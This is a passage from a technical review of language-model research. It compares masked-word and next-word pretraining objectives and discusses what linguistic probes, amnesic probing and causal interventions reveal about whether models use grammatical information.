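Running Holmes on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about six GPU-days to compute the vectors and two more to run the probes. Waldis and colleagues therefore made a smaller version, FlashHolmes, which leaves out 18 datasets with restrictive licences and keeps one in 32 of the training examples. It needs about 3 percent of the computation and usually places a model within 1.5 ranks of its position on Holmes. That is accurate enough to sort 59 very different models, but two models that differ only in their objective could easily be adjacent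 in the ranking, and FlashHolmes might put them in the wrong order. Oota and colleagues used FlashHolmes to study compressed models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, but all of them were decoders, so the study doesn't compare the two objectives.

### What else could explain the gap?

The encoders and decoders in Holmes differ in more than their objective. For example, BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, and Pythia on The Pile, a large mixed collection. Later training matters too. The chat version of the largest Llama-2, which was further trained on instructions, had a 24 percent higher winning rate on morphology than the original.

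Holmes also probes only the last layer. Voita and colleagues found that the upper layers of a next-word model lose information about the current word as they shift to predicting the next one. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) probed six models for parse trees at many depths, and in all six the score peaked before the last layer. In GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters, it peaked at the eighth of 29 points, so a last-layer probe probably gives that model far too low a score. But BERT and GPT-2 both peaked at the sixteenth of 26 points, so it isn't clear that probing the last layer puts small decoders at a special disadvantage. In Li and colleagues' matched models, next-word prediction even scored higher than masked-word prediction on parts of speech at the last layer, though the probes may have had too little training.

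Minimal-pair tests require neither a probe nor a choice of layer. On BLiMP, Graichen and colleagues found that encoders tend to beat decoders of the same size or with the same amount of training text. They argue that unequal access to context can't be the whole reason, since a decoder has processed the entire sentence by the time it has computed the sentence's probability. However, masked-word models are usually scored by hiding one word at a time and leaving the rest visible, so their predictions draw on more context. None of the encoders in their data had more than 1 billion parameters. Across 1,557 scores from outside the benchmarks, the language and the grammatical phenomenon significantly predicted accuracy, but the type of model did not.

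### Pairs that differ in two ways

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences by training Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoders in six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same layers, data and training schedule. They differ only in their objective (masked words for the encoder, next words for the decoder) and in the direction of attention (whether a word can draw on later words). All the pairs trained on 2 trillion tokens except the largest, which trained on a third of that because the researchers ran short of computing time.

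Weller and colleagues then trained each finished model on the opposite objective for another 50 billion tokens (again a third of that for the largest). These are the results on the inference task MNLI after fine-tuning:

| Parameters | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder, then masked words | Encoder, then next words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
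| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 |

The encoder scores higher at every size, by 1.9 to 3.6 points. Weller and colleagues emphasise that the 400-million encoder (91.3) also scores higher than the 1-billion decoder after its retraining on masked words (89.0). But the larger model had seen much less text, so the comparisons between models of the same size are fairer.

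The last two columns are more informative about the cause. At every size, the model trained first on masked-word prediction and then on next-word prediction beats the model trained in the reverse order. If each model kept the attention pattern of its final stage during fine-tuning, then models that could use only earlier words beat models that could use words on both sides. In that case, access to later words at test time can't explain the whole gap, and some effect of the long first stage must have lasted.

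The second stage was very short, though. Its 50 billion tokens were 2.5 percent of 2 trillion, and with 15 percent of them hidden, the retrained decoder made only about 7.5 billion masked-word predictions. Even so, it nearly matched the encoder on document retrieval. At 1 billion parameters, the retrained decoder scored 43.2, against 41.7 before retraining and 43.4 for the encoder. On a set of mostly generative tasks, the decoders did better, scoring 53.1 to 48.2 at 400 million parameters.

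### Do the Ettin pairs differ in what they know about language?

MNLI and retrieval are downstream tasks, and Weller and colleagues did not probe the frozen models for linguistic labels. They did test the models without fine-tuning on two tasks that depend on coreference. WinoGender tests whether a model can identify which of two people a pronoun refers to, and the Winograd schema challenge uses pronoun puzzles that require some common sense.

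| Test | Encoder, 400M | Decoder, 400M | Encoder, 1B | Decoder, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGender | 70.3 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 56.7 |
| Winograd | 70.7 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 79.1 |

The 15-point gap on WinoGender is about six standard errors. The decoders are slightly ahead on Winograd, but the published scores are consistent with a 273-question test, so the 400-million-parameter models differ by only three answers. It would be odd if masked-word prediction taught models coreference but improved their scores on only one of these tests.

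The scoring method may explain part of the difference. Weller and colleagues had the encoders fill in blanks, whereas a decoder continues a text from left to right. When they retrained the 400-million-parameter encoder to predict next words, its WinoGender score fell from 70.3 to 54.0, barely above chance. The model could have forgotten how to resolve pronouns over 50 billion tokens of retraining, but it seems at least as likely that it kept much of that knowledge and the new format did not bring it out. Probes on its frozen vectors would help decide between these explanations.

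The best linguistic test of the pairs so far also uses probabilities instead of probes. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* tested 36 models on constructions such as "let alone". The sentence "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the tiny rock is easier to lift. A model that has learned this should raise the probability of "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" more after "let alone" than after "or". The comparison with "or" is needed because a model could assign the true statement a higher probability based only on what it has learned about rocks.

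The three best models were Pythia with 12 billion parameters, the Ettin encoder with 400 million and the Ettin decoder with 1 billion. So the Ettin encoder beat its matched decoder at 400 million parameters, and the decoder beat its matched encoder at 1 billion. Across all 36 models, only the number of parameters had a significant effect, and the objective did not. According to the paper, the scores for the two kinds of model aren't directly comparable, because encoders were scored on the one word that differs ("easier" or "harder") and decoders on the whole second sentence.

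No published study appears to have run a full linguistic probing suite on the Ettin pairs, the largest matched masked-word and next-word models, although both the models and the largest probing suite are public. Voita et al. and Li et al. probed matched models trained on far less text.

### Does the order of the objectives matter?

For *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained most of them on up to 100 billion tokens of the same web text in the same order. Some models learned to predict masked words, some learned to predict next words, and some learned next words first and then masked words. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on twelve datasets, with six learning rates and five random seeds. During fine-tuning, every model could use context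 from both sides, including the models that had never done so in pretraining.

Masked-word prediction was better for classifying texts and much better for answering questions about a passage. For labelling named entities, next-word prediction did equally well, and clearly better at 610 million parameters. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that names depend less on context from both sides. Entity labelling is the closest of their tasks to a linguistic probe, but fine-tuning changes all the weights, so none of these results shows what the pretrained vectors contained.

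Next-word models also learned faster at first, leading on classification and question answering for about the first 10,000 steps, or 24 billion tokens, before the masked-word models overtook them. This suggests combining the two objectives. With the total number of steps fixed, training on next-word prediction for the first quarter and masked-word prediction for the rest reliably beat masked-word prediction alone at all three training lengths tested.

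They also gave finished models of both kinds 22,000 more steps of masked-word training. The model first trained on next words was then clearly better at classification, and it caught up on question answering and retrieval. This seems to contradict Ettin, in which decoders retrained on masked words still did worse than encoders on MNLI. Weller and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training text. They argue that next-word models benefit from learning something at every word, and that this advantage is still present at 100 billion tokens but gone by 2 trillion.

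The length of the second stage may matter as well. The extra masked-word training made up about a third of all steps in the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, compared with 2.5 percent of the tokens in Ettin. The two studies also differ in the total amount of text, so a single experiment that varied both that amount and the share of the second stage could settle whether the length matters.

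### Why would a detour through next words help?

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, looked for the cause inside the network. They adapted existing encoders to biomedical text, training two groups on the same text. One group predicted masked words throughout, while the other switched to predicting next words and then returned to masked words for a further 10 percent of that training. On eight French tasks, this detour raised the smaller model's average score from 58.9 to 61.6. In English, where the original encoder had probably already read some biomedical text, the gains were only 0.3 to 0.8 points.

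The researchers compared the two kinds of model layer by layer to find where the detour had an effect. Two masked-word models with different random seeds also differ, so the researchers divided the effect of the detour by the difference between seeds. In the lowest eight of the 22 layers, the detour changed the vectors 5 to 44 times as much as changing the seed did. In the middle and upper layers, the ratio was close to 1.

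They then froze some of the layers during training:

| Frozen layers | When | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.6 |
| Lowest eight | during next-word training | 59.3 |
| Next seven | during next-word training | 61.2 |
| Lowest eight | during the return to masked words | 61.2 |

Freezing the lowest layers during the detour removed nearly all of the benefit, and the resulting score was not significantly different from that of masked-word training alone. This is good evidence that the benefit depends on changes to those layers. But copying the changed layers into the masked-word model did not transfer the benefit and slightly lowered the score on one test, presumably because the layers above had adapted to different input.

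Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the effect of the next-word detour to the number of predictions, since next-word training corrects the model at every token and masked-word training at only some of them. They may be right, but the detour also changed the direction of attention and removed the blanks from the text. A next-word detour that corrected the model at only 30 percent of tokens would have tested their explanation directly.

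In another test, the researchers froze the models, inserted a medical fact into a document and trained a probe to detect the fact. The probe was right 62.2 percent of the time with the detour and 51.6 percent without it, and the gap was largest when the fact was in the middle of the document. But this test measures memory for content over long passages, and the rest of the evaluation consists of biomedical tasks, so the detour's effect on grammar or coreference is unknown.

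### Two objectives on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge is a competition to train language models on no more text than a child might encounter, with limits of 10 million and 100 million words. The fixed limit gives entrants a reason to train a model on the same text in more than one way.

AntLM (Yu et al., 2024) alternates between periods of next-word and masked-word training, switching the attention pattern each time. According to Touchent and de la Clergerie, this raised scores by 2.2 points for an encoder and 1.0 for a decoder with 10 million words of training data. GPT-BERT (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024) mixes the two objectives in one network. To make them compatible, it predicts each masked word from the vector just before it, as a next-word model does. Weller and colleagues used the same method when they retrained their decoders.

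The BabyLM evaluation combines minimal pairs with fine-tuned tasks, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean better grammar. Small models can also score too low on a test for the results to show any effect of their objectives. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, no model with a BabyLM-sized training set scored above chance on the meaning of "let alone" and similar phrases.

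### Probing a diffusion model

A masked diffusion model uses masked-word prediction to write text. It starts with many blanks and fills them in over a series of steps, and it can revise its guesses as it goes. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) probed one such model, the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA. Lu masked 40 percent of the tokens in short Wikipedia passages, had the model fill them in over 32 steps, and saved the last-layer vector at each masked position after every step.

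| What the linear probe predicts | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9 | 60.2 |
| Broad class of meaning | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| The exact token | 13.4 | 15.5 |

Lu emphasises that the broad labels are much easier to recover than the exact token at every step. This is partly because the token probe had to choose among more than 3,000 possible answers, and a third of the correct ones never appeared in its training data. The small change over time seems more interesting. The part-of-speech score rose by only 2.3 points, less than the spread between runs, so the model had most of this information before it filled in any blanks.

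These scores aren't comparable with ordinary tagging results, where the model can see the word it is tagging. Lu also had no next-word model of the same size and training to compare with, so the study doesn't show whether diffusion teaches more or less about language.

### How could researchers separate the causes?

Even the Ettin pairs differ in attention as well as objective, because next-word prediction works only if the model can't access the words to the right. A masked-word model can work with either attention pattern, but limiting it to the words on the left would discard half of the context. So researchers nearly always change the objective and the attention together.

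A masked-word model also makes fewer predictions than a next-word model, since it predicts only the hidden tokens. Hiding too many would leave too little context to predict them from. BERT hides 15 percent of tokens, and Ettin's encoders hid 30 percent for most of their training. Over 2 trillion tokens, an Ettin encoder therefore made about 0.6 trillion predictions, while the paired decoder made about 2 trillion. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried hiding 20 to 50 percent and found no ratio that was best for every task, though larger models tended to do better with higher ratios.

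This handicap shrinks when a model reads the same text repeatedly, because each pass hides different words. If each pass hides a random share $p$ of the tokens, the share predicted at least once after $e$ passes is

$$1-(1-p)^e.$$

If each word is masked with probability $p=0.15$ on each pass, a masked-word model will have predicted about 80 percent of the words at least once after ten passes. A next-word model predicts the same words from the same context on every pass. The share of words predicted per pass should therefore matter more for a model like Ettin, which trains on a huge corpus, than for a BabyLM model, which makes many passes over a small one.

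Four models with the same text and network would be enough to separate these factors:

| Model | Attention | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, ordinary masked-word | both sides | the 30% of tokens that are hidden |
| $B$ | earlier words only | the 30% of tokens that are hidden |
| $C$ | earlier words only | a random 30% of next words |
| $D$, ordinary next-word | earlier words only | every next word |

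The total difference on a probing task then splits into three:

$$s(A)-s(D)=[s(A)-s(B)]+[s(B)-s(C)]+[s(C)-s(D)].$$

The first bracket measures the effect of attention, and the last measures the effect of the number of predictions. The middle one is what remains for the kind of prediction, and it may well be small. Once a model can look only to the left, guessing a hidden word is almost the same task as guessing the next one, but with some earlier words missing. If so, much of what researchers call the effect of the objective is an effect of attention. The last bracket may not be small, since in experiments by Ahuja and colleagues, small transformers consistently adopted the structural rule only when they had to predict every token.

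Part of this needs no new training, because Weller and colleagues released a checkpoint of each Ettin model for every 8.5 billion tokens. An encoder trained on 1.7 trillion tokens has made about as many predictions as a decoder trained on 510 billion, and both checkpoints come from the first phase of training, before the learning rate falls. Comparing the Holmes results for such a pair with those for a pair trained on equal amounts of text would show how much the number of predictions matters.

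Probing only the best layer won't make up for the decoder's missing context. One remedy is to test labels that depend only on earlier words, as Voita and colleagues did when they split supertags into a left and a right part. Another is to give the decoder each sentence twice and probe the second copy, which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues mention as a way to restore two-sided context. In "She said that office was closed. She said that office was closed", the second "that" comes after a complete copy of the sentence, so the decoder at least has the information it needs to tag the word.

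## Do models use the knowledge that probes find?

A high probing score does not by itself show that a model relies on the information, or that it gets the grammar right. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", where the verb should be "goes" because "boy" is singular.

| Claim about subject number | Evidence for it | How the next claim can still fail |
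|---|---|---|
| It is readable | A probe identifies "boy" as singular from its vector | The model picks the verb that matches the nearest noun, "keys" |
| The model uses it | Changing the number in the vector changes the odds of "goes" | "Keys" has a stronger influence, so the model still prefers "go" |
| The model is right | The model prefers "goes" | – |

Being right doesn't prove use either. In "The boy ___ to the movies", a model that matches the nearest noun also chooses "goes".

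### Properties the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders for natural language inference on data in which a property such as tense was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. For tense, they kept the 69,652 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs in which both sentences had a past-tense main verb. They made similar sets with only singular subjects and only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary pairs.

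The table gives probing accuracy for an encoder that averages the states of a bidirectional LSTM. Guessing would score 50.

| Initial word vectors | Training pairs | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Ordinary | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| GloVe | Property held constant | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| Random | Ordinary | 63.8 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
| Random | Property held constant | 63.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 |

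Holding the property constant changed the scores by less than a point. Starting from random word vectors lowered them by 10 to 20 points, so much of the information came from GloVe rather than the inference task. The same concern applies to Kim and colleagues' encoders, which all started from ELMo's word vectors.

The control was imperfect because an automatic parser selected the sentences, and its labels matched those of the probing suite only 88 to 89 percent of the time. The "constant" property therefore probably varied a little. In an artificial task that avoids this problem, Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller vectors made the "c" harder to detect without hurting the main task, which suggests that networks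 keep useless information when their vectors are large enough.

These experiments show that a probe can find a property in a network's representation even when the task doesn't require it. They don't show whether the trained network's predictions depend on that property. To test that, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the predictions change.

### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), the researchers erased a property from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. The procedure has four steps:

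1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as part of speech, from each word's final vector.
2. Remove the directions in the vectors that the probe relied on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a probe does no more than one point better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

For a probe with a single weight vector $\theta$, step 2 turns a vector $r$ into

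$$r' = r-\frac{\theta^{\top}r}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta.$$

If $r=(3,4)$ and $\theta=(1,0)$, the result is $(0,4)$. Neither the probe nor BERT can then get anything from the first number, even if it also carried other information.

Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives the correct labels back to the model and retrains its output layer to see whether the missing property accounts for the damage.

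These are the results when BERT can see the word it is predicting. Its accuracy before any removal was about 94 percent.

| Property | Most common label | Probe | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine parts of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
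| Entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Phrase starts | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Phrase ends | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can find in BERT's output layer but that BERT doesn't use there. A probe finds them easily, yet removing them slightly improves word prediction. When Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, with the target word masked, removal from the middle layers had the largest effect. BERT may use the boundaries in those layers and no longer need them by the output layer.

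Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probing accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance. The table doesn't support this well. Entities have the highest probing accuracy, but always guessing the most common label scores 86.1 on them. If we subtract this baseline for each property, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and the loss in word prediction rises from about zero to 0.77, though six properties are too few for this to be significant. The losses also follow exactly the same order as the number of directions removed, which is why Elazar and colleagues themselves warn against ranking properties by importance.

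BERT predicts masked words, as in its pretraining, with 57.0 percent accuracy. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowers this to 33.3 percent, while removing random directions lowers it only to 54.6. Accuracy drops most on function words. It falls from 78.0 to 4.3 percent on conjunctions, but only from 42.9 to 34.3 on nouns. In one sentence, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate". The masked result for dependency labels is meaningless because the procedure removed 820 directions from vectors that contain only 768 numbers. This leaves nothing in the vectors, and random removal gave exactly the same accuracy.

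Removing coarse part-of-speech information from masked words did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read this information accurately only towards the last layers. The layer with the best probing score may therefore not be the one where the information matters most.

### What else does the removal destroy?

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that even a good probe identifies the wrong directions. Suppose a network classifies people by profession, and profession is correlated with gender in the data. A probe for gender tends to rely partly on profession, even if the network's vectors contain a perfect signal for gender, because using both signals can separate the classes by a wider margin. Removing the probe's direction also removes some information about profession.

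They tested this on classifiers that did not need the property. One judged whether two sentences contradict each other and was trained on data in which the presence of negation words did not vary, so removing negation should not have hurt its accuracy. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, repeated projection eventually reduced its accuracy to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

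The random control probably wouldn't prevent this mistake, since random directions overlap less with the information needed for the task. Giving the labels back is a better safeguard, because knowing whether a sentence contains "not" can't fully replace lost information about contradiction.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of the BERT experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE is mathematically guaranteed to remove everything a linear probe could use. For fine-grained parts of speech, each method removed 45 directions, while repeated projection removed 765. The table shows word prediction accuracy, which again starts from 94.1 percent.

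| Property removed | Repeated projection | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

In this rerun, repeated projection did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses those two properties. Mean projection and LEACE did more damage than random removal for all three, since removing the same small number of random directions left accuracy at about 94 percent. There is therefore still evidence that BERT's output layer uses parts of speech, but the effect is much smaller than the original study suggested.

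Kumar and colleagues' objection also applies to these methods. If the words with one label differ from the rest in some correlated property, the difference between the averages reflects that property too. The two methods' estimates of the effect differ by up to 7 points.

The effect of removing information is easier to interpret when the model is tested on a more specific behaviour. Lasri and colleagues removed grammatical number from BERT and tested it on subject–verb agreement, which requires number. They conclude that BERT uses linear encodings of number, which are separate for nouns and verbs. The information passes from the noun to the verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other words in the sentence. They used repeated projection, so the same doubts apply, but other methods also suggest that models use grammatical information. Millière describes an experiment in which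 altering BERT's encoding of whether a word was inside a relative clause changed its agreement predictions in the way the grammar requires.

### Do models with better probing scores have better grammar?

Agarwal and colleagues skipped the question of use and compared what probes can read with how models behave. Their 32 models had up to 8 billion parameters and included 21 decoders, seven encoders and four models with both parts. For each model, they trained three kinds of probe to recover parse trees from *Wall Street Journal* sentences. The best known, the structural probe, learns a matrix $B$ such that

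$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_{ij},$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two words and $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between them in the tree. The second probe is a variant of this one, and the third picks out each word's grammatical head. The researchers subtracted each word's context-free vector first, to reduce the influence of word meaning.

They then applied the probes to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP, the suite of minimal pairs, and fitted

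$$\text{BLiMP accuracy}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,(\text{share of tree links recovered})+\varepsilon.$$

| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Variation explained (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 4.9% |
| Variant of the structural probe | 0.127 | 0.157 | 3.5% |
| Grammatical head | 0.000 | 0.998 | none |

A model that scores 10 points higher on the structural probe would be expected to score only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, and even that relation could be due to chance. The probes were no better at predicting performance on subject–verb agreement, which might be expected to require linking the subject to its verb. Of the 13 phenomena, only reflexives, as in "Many girls insulted themselves", were significantly related to probe scores, and only for the first two probes.

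That exception is doubtful. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words' GloVe vectors are, using only pairs with the same part of speech. By design, the control contains no information about sentence structure, yet it explained 30 percent of the variation between models on irregular word forms. With 13 phenomena to test, a probe can correlate with results on one of them for reasons unrelated to syntax.

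Comparisons within each model gave similar results. On four difficult sets, the researchers checked whether the probe found the one link that mattered, such as that between "prints" and "aggravate" in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina". On three of those sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40 to 60 percent of the time for most models. Only eight of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models with significantly better parse trees for the pairs they got right.

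Several things weaken the conclusion that probing fails to predict behaviour:

- The estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the structural probe's slope runs from about −0.04 to 0.30, so a gain of 3 BLiMP points for every 10 points on the probe is still possible. The models also aren't fully independent, since many belong to the same families.
- All 32 models went into one regression, although BLiMP scores for encoders and decoders aren't directly comparable. A relation among decoders alone could disappear in the mixture.
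- The match rate depends on how often the probe and the model succeed. If a probe finds the link in 90 percent of sentences and the model gets 60 percent of the pairs right, they would agree 58 percent of the time even if the two were unrelated.
- Recovering a whole parse tree may be the wrong test. A model needs only a few links for most pairs, and some BLiMP phenomena depend on meaning as well.

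A probe can also look for acceptability directly. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tried this on the same 67 sets with 25 models. The probe's success rate ranged from 13.4 percent of sets for the smallest Pythia model to 94.0 percent for Qwen3-14B, and it rose with model size. Such a probe might track behaviour better than one for parse trees, but it would still not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Agarwal and colleagues likewise made no interventions, so a model in their study could depend heavily on its parse information and still get the pairs wrong for other reasons.

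### Readable, but without effect

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested whether a linear probe could read the target answer from a model's state, and whether the model used that information, at eight points in the training of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The probe could read the answer almost perfectly from the first point tested, after 1,000 steps. Xun then pushed the model's state along the direction the probe had found, to see whether the right answer became more likely. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point, this had no more effect than a push in a random direction. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the right answer less likely.

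Xun describes this as information becoming readable before it becomes causal. But the push had no detectable effect on any model at the end of training, so these data don't show the second stage. The tasks contrasted answer formats, not grammar, and near-perfect scores after 1,000 steps suggest that the answer was easy to read from the prompt. Without a probe on the untrained networks, it isn't clear that the models had learned this information at all. The models could also rely on a different direction from the one the probe found.

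Research on another topic gives some support to that last possibility. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke down a probe for whether statements are true into many smaller features of the model's state. Removing the features that the probe weighted most changed the model's behaviour in 6.1 percent of cases. Choosing which features to remove partly by how active they were raised this to 17.6 percent.

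Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid the mismatch by not using a probe to choose the direction. To make the subject plural in "The key ___ on the table", they move the model's final state $h$ towards "are" and away from "is":

$$h' = h+\alpha\,(w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}}),$$

where $w$ is the vector the output layer uses to score each word and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. They judge the result by two standards that *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) also uses. An intervention should change the intended property completely, and it should leave other properties alone. The second standard is also called selectivity, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure.

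On agreement sentences with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method scored 0.94 for changing subject number and 0.81 for leaving a nearby noun's number unchanged, where 1 is perfect. An older method that relies on a probe's direction scored 0.95 and 0.65. But the new method can't show that the model normally uses subject number to choose a verb, because the score of "are" relative to "is" must rise by $\alpha\lVert w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}}\rVert^2$ whatever the model has learned about subjects. A separate probe then classifies the subject as plural, which is more informative because it means the direction that favours plural verbs overlaps with the one that encodes subject number.

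### Could two objectives tie on a suite and differ in use?

They could. One way to measure the difference is to compare how much two models lose when the same property is removed. Let $y_{\text{random}}(A)$ be model $A$'s accuracy on some behaviour after the removal of random directions, and $y_{\text{property}}(A)$ its accuracy after the removal of the property. Then

$$U(A)=y_{\text{random}}(A)-y_{\text{property}}(A)$$

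is a rough measure of use. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' figures for fine parts of speech in BERT give $U=28.5$ points with mean projection and 23 with LEACE. Two objectives could have equal probing scores, so that $\Delta_k=0$, and quite different values of $U$.

Models with different pretraining objectives may score similarly on probes. Graichen and colleagues analysed 1,577 probing results on syntax and found that being a next-word model had no significant effect on accuracy (coefficient 0.018, standard error 0.03). The pooled studies differ in many ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Even if the scores are similar, the models could differ in how they use their knowledge of syntax, which probing scores would miss.

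Measuring $U$ fairly for two objectives is difficult. A word's part of speech bears directly on a masked-word model's prediction of that word, but it affects a next-word model's prediction only through which words tend to follow. Subject–verb agreement would be a better behaviour to test, because both kinds of model can choose between "goes" and "go".

Elazar, Lasri, Dobrzeniecka and their colleagues all ran their removal experiments on BERT, so their results don't settle the matter. In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) intervened on eight BabyLM models, four for each of the challenge's two text limits. They masked one word and measured how much the model's prediction for another word changed. In "I was so happy that I won that I smiled", for example, "so" belongs with the second "that", and masking the second "that" should therefore affect the prediction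 of "so" more than masking the first.

GPT-BERT, the mixed-objective model, passed this test on 93.5 percent of sentences after training on 100 million words. The other three models of that size scored between 71.0 and 87.1 percent. But the percentages are consistent with a test of only 31 sentences, in which case GPT-BERT's lead over the next best model would be two sentences. The models also differ in architecture and training text, so the result can't be credited to the mixed objective. Rozner and colleagues changed the input words instead of the internal vectors, so their test shows that a prediction depends on the word "that". It doesn't show whether the model uses the information a probe would find.
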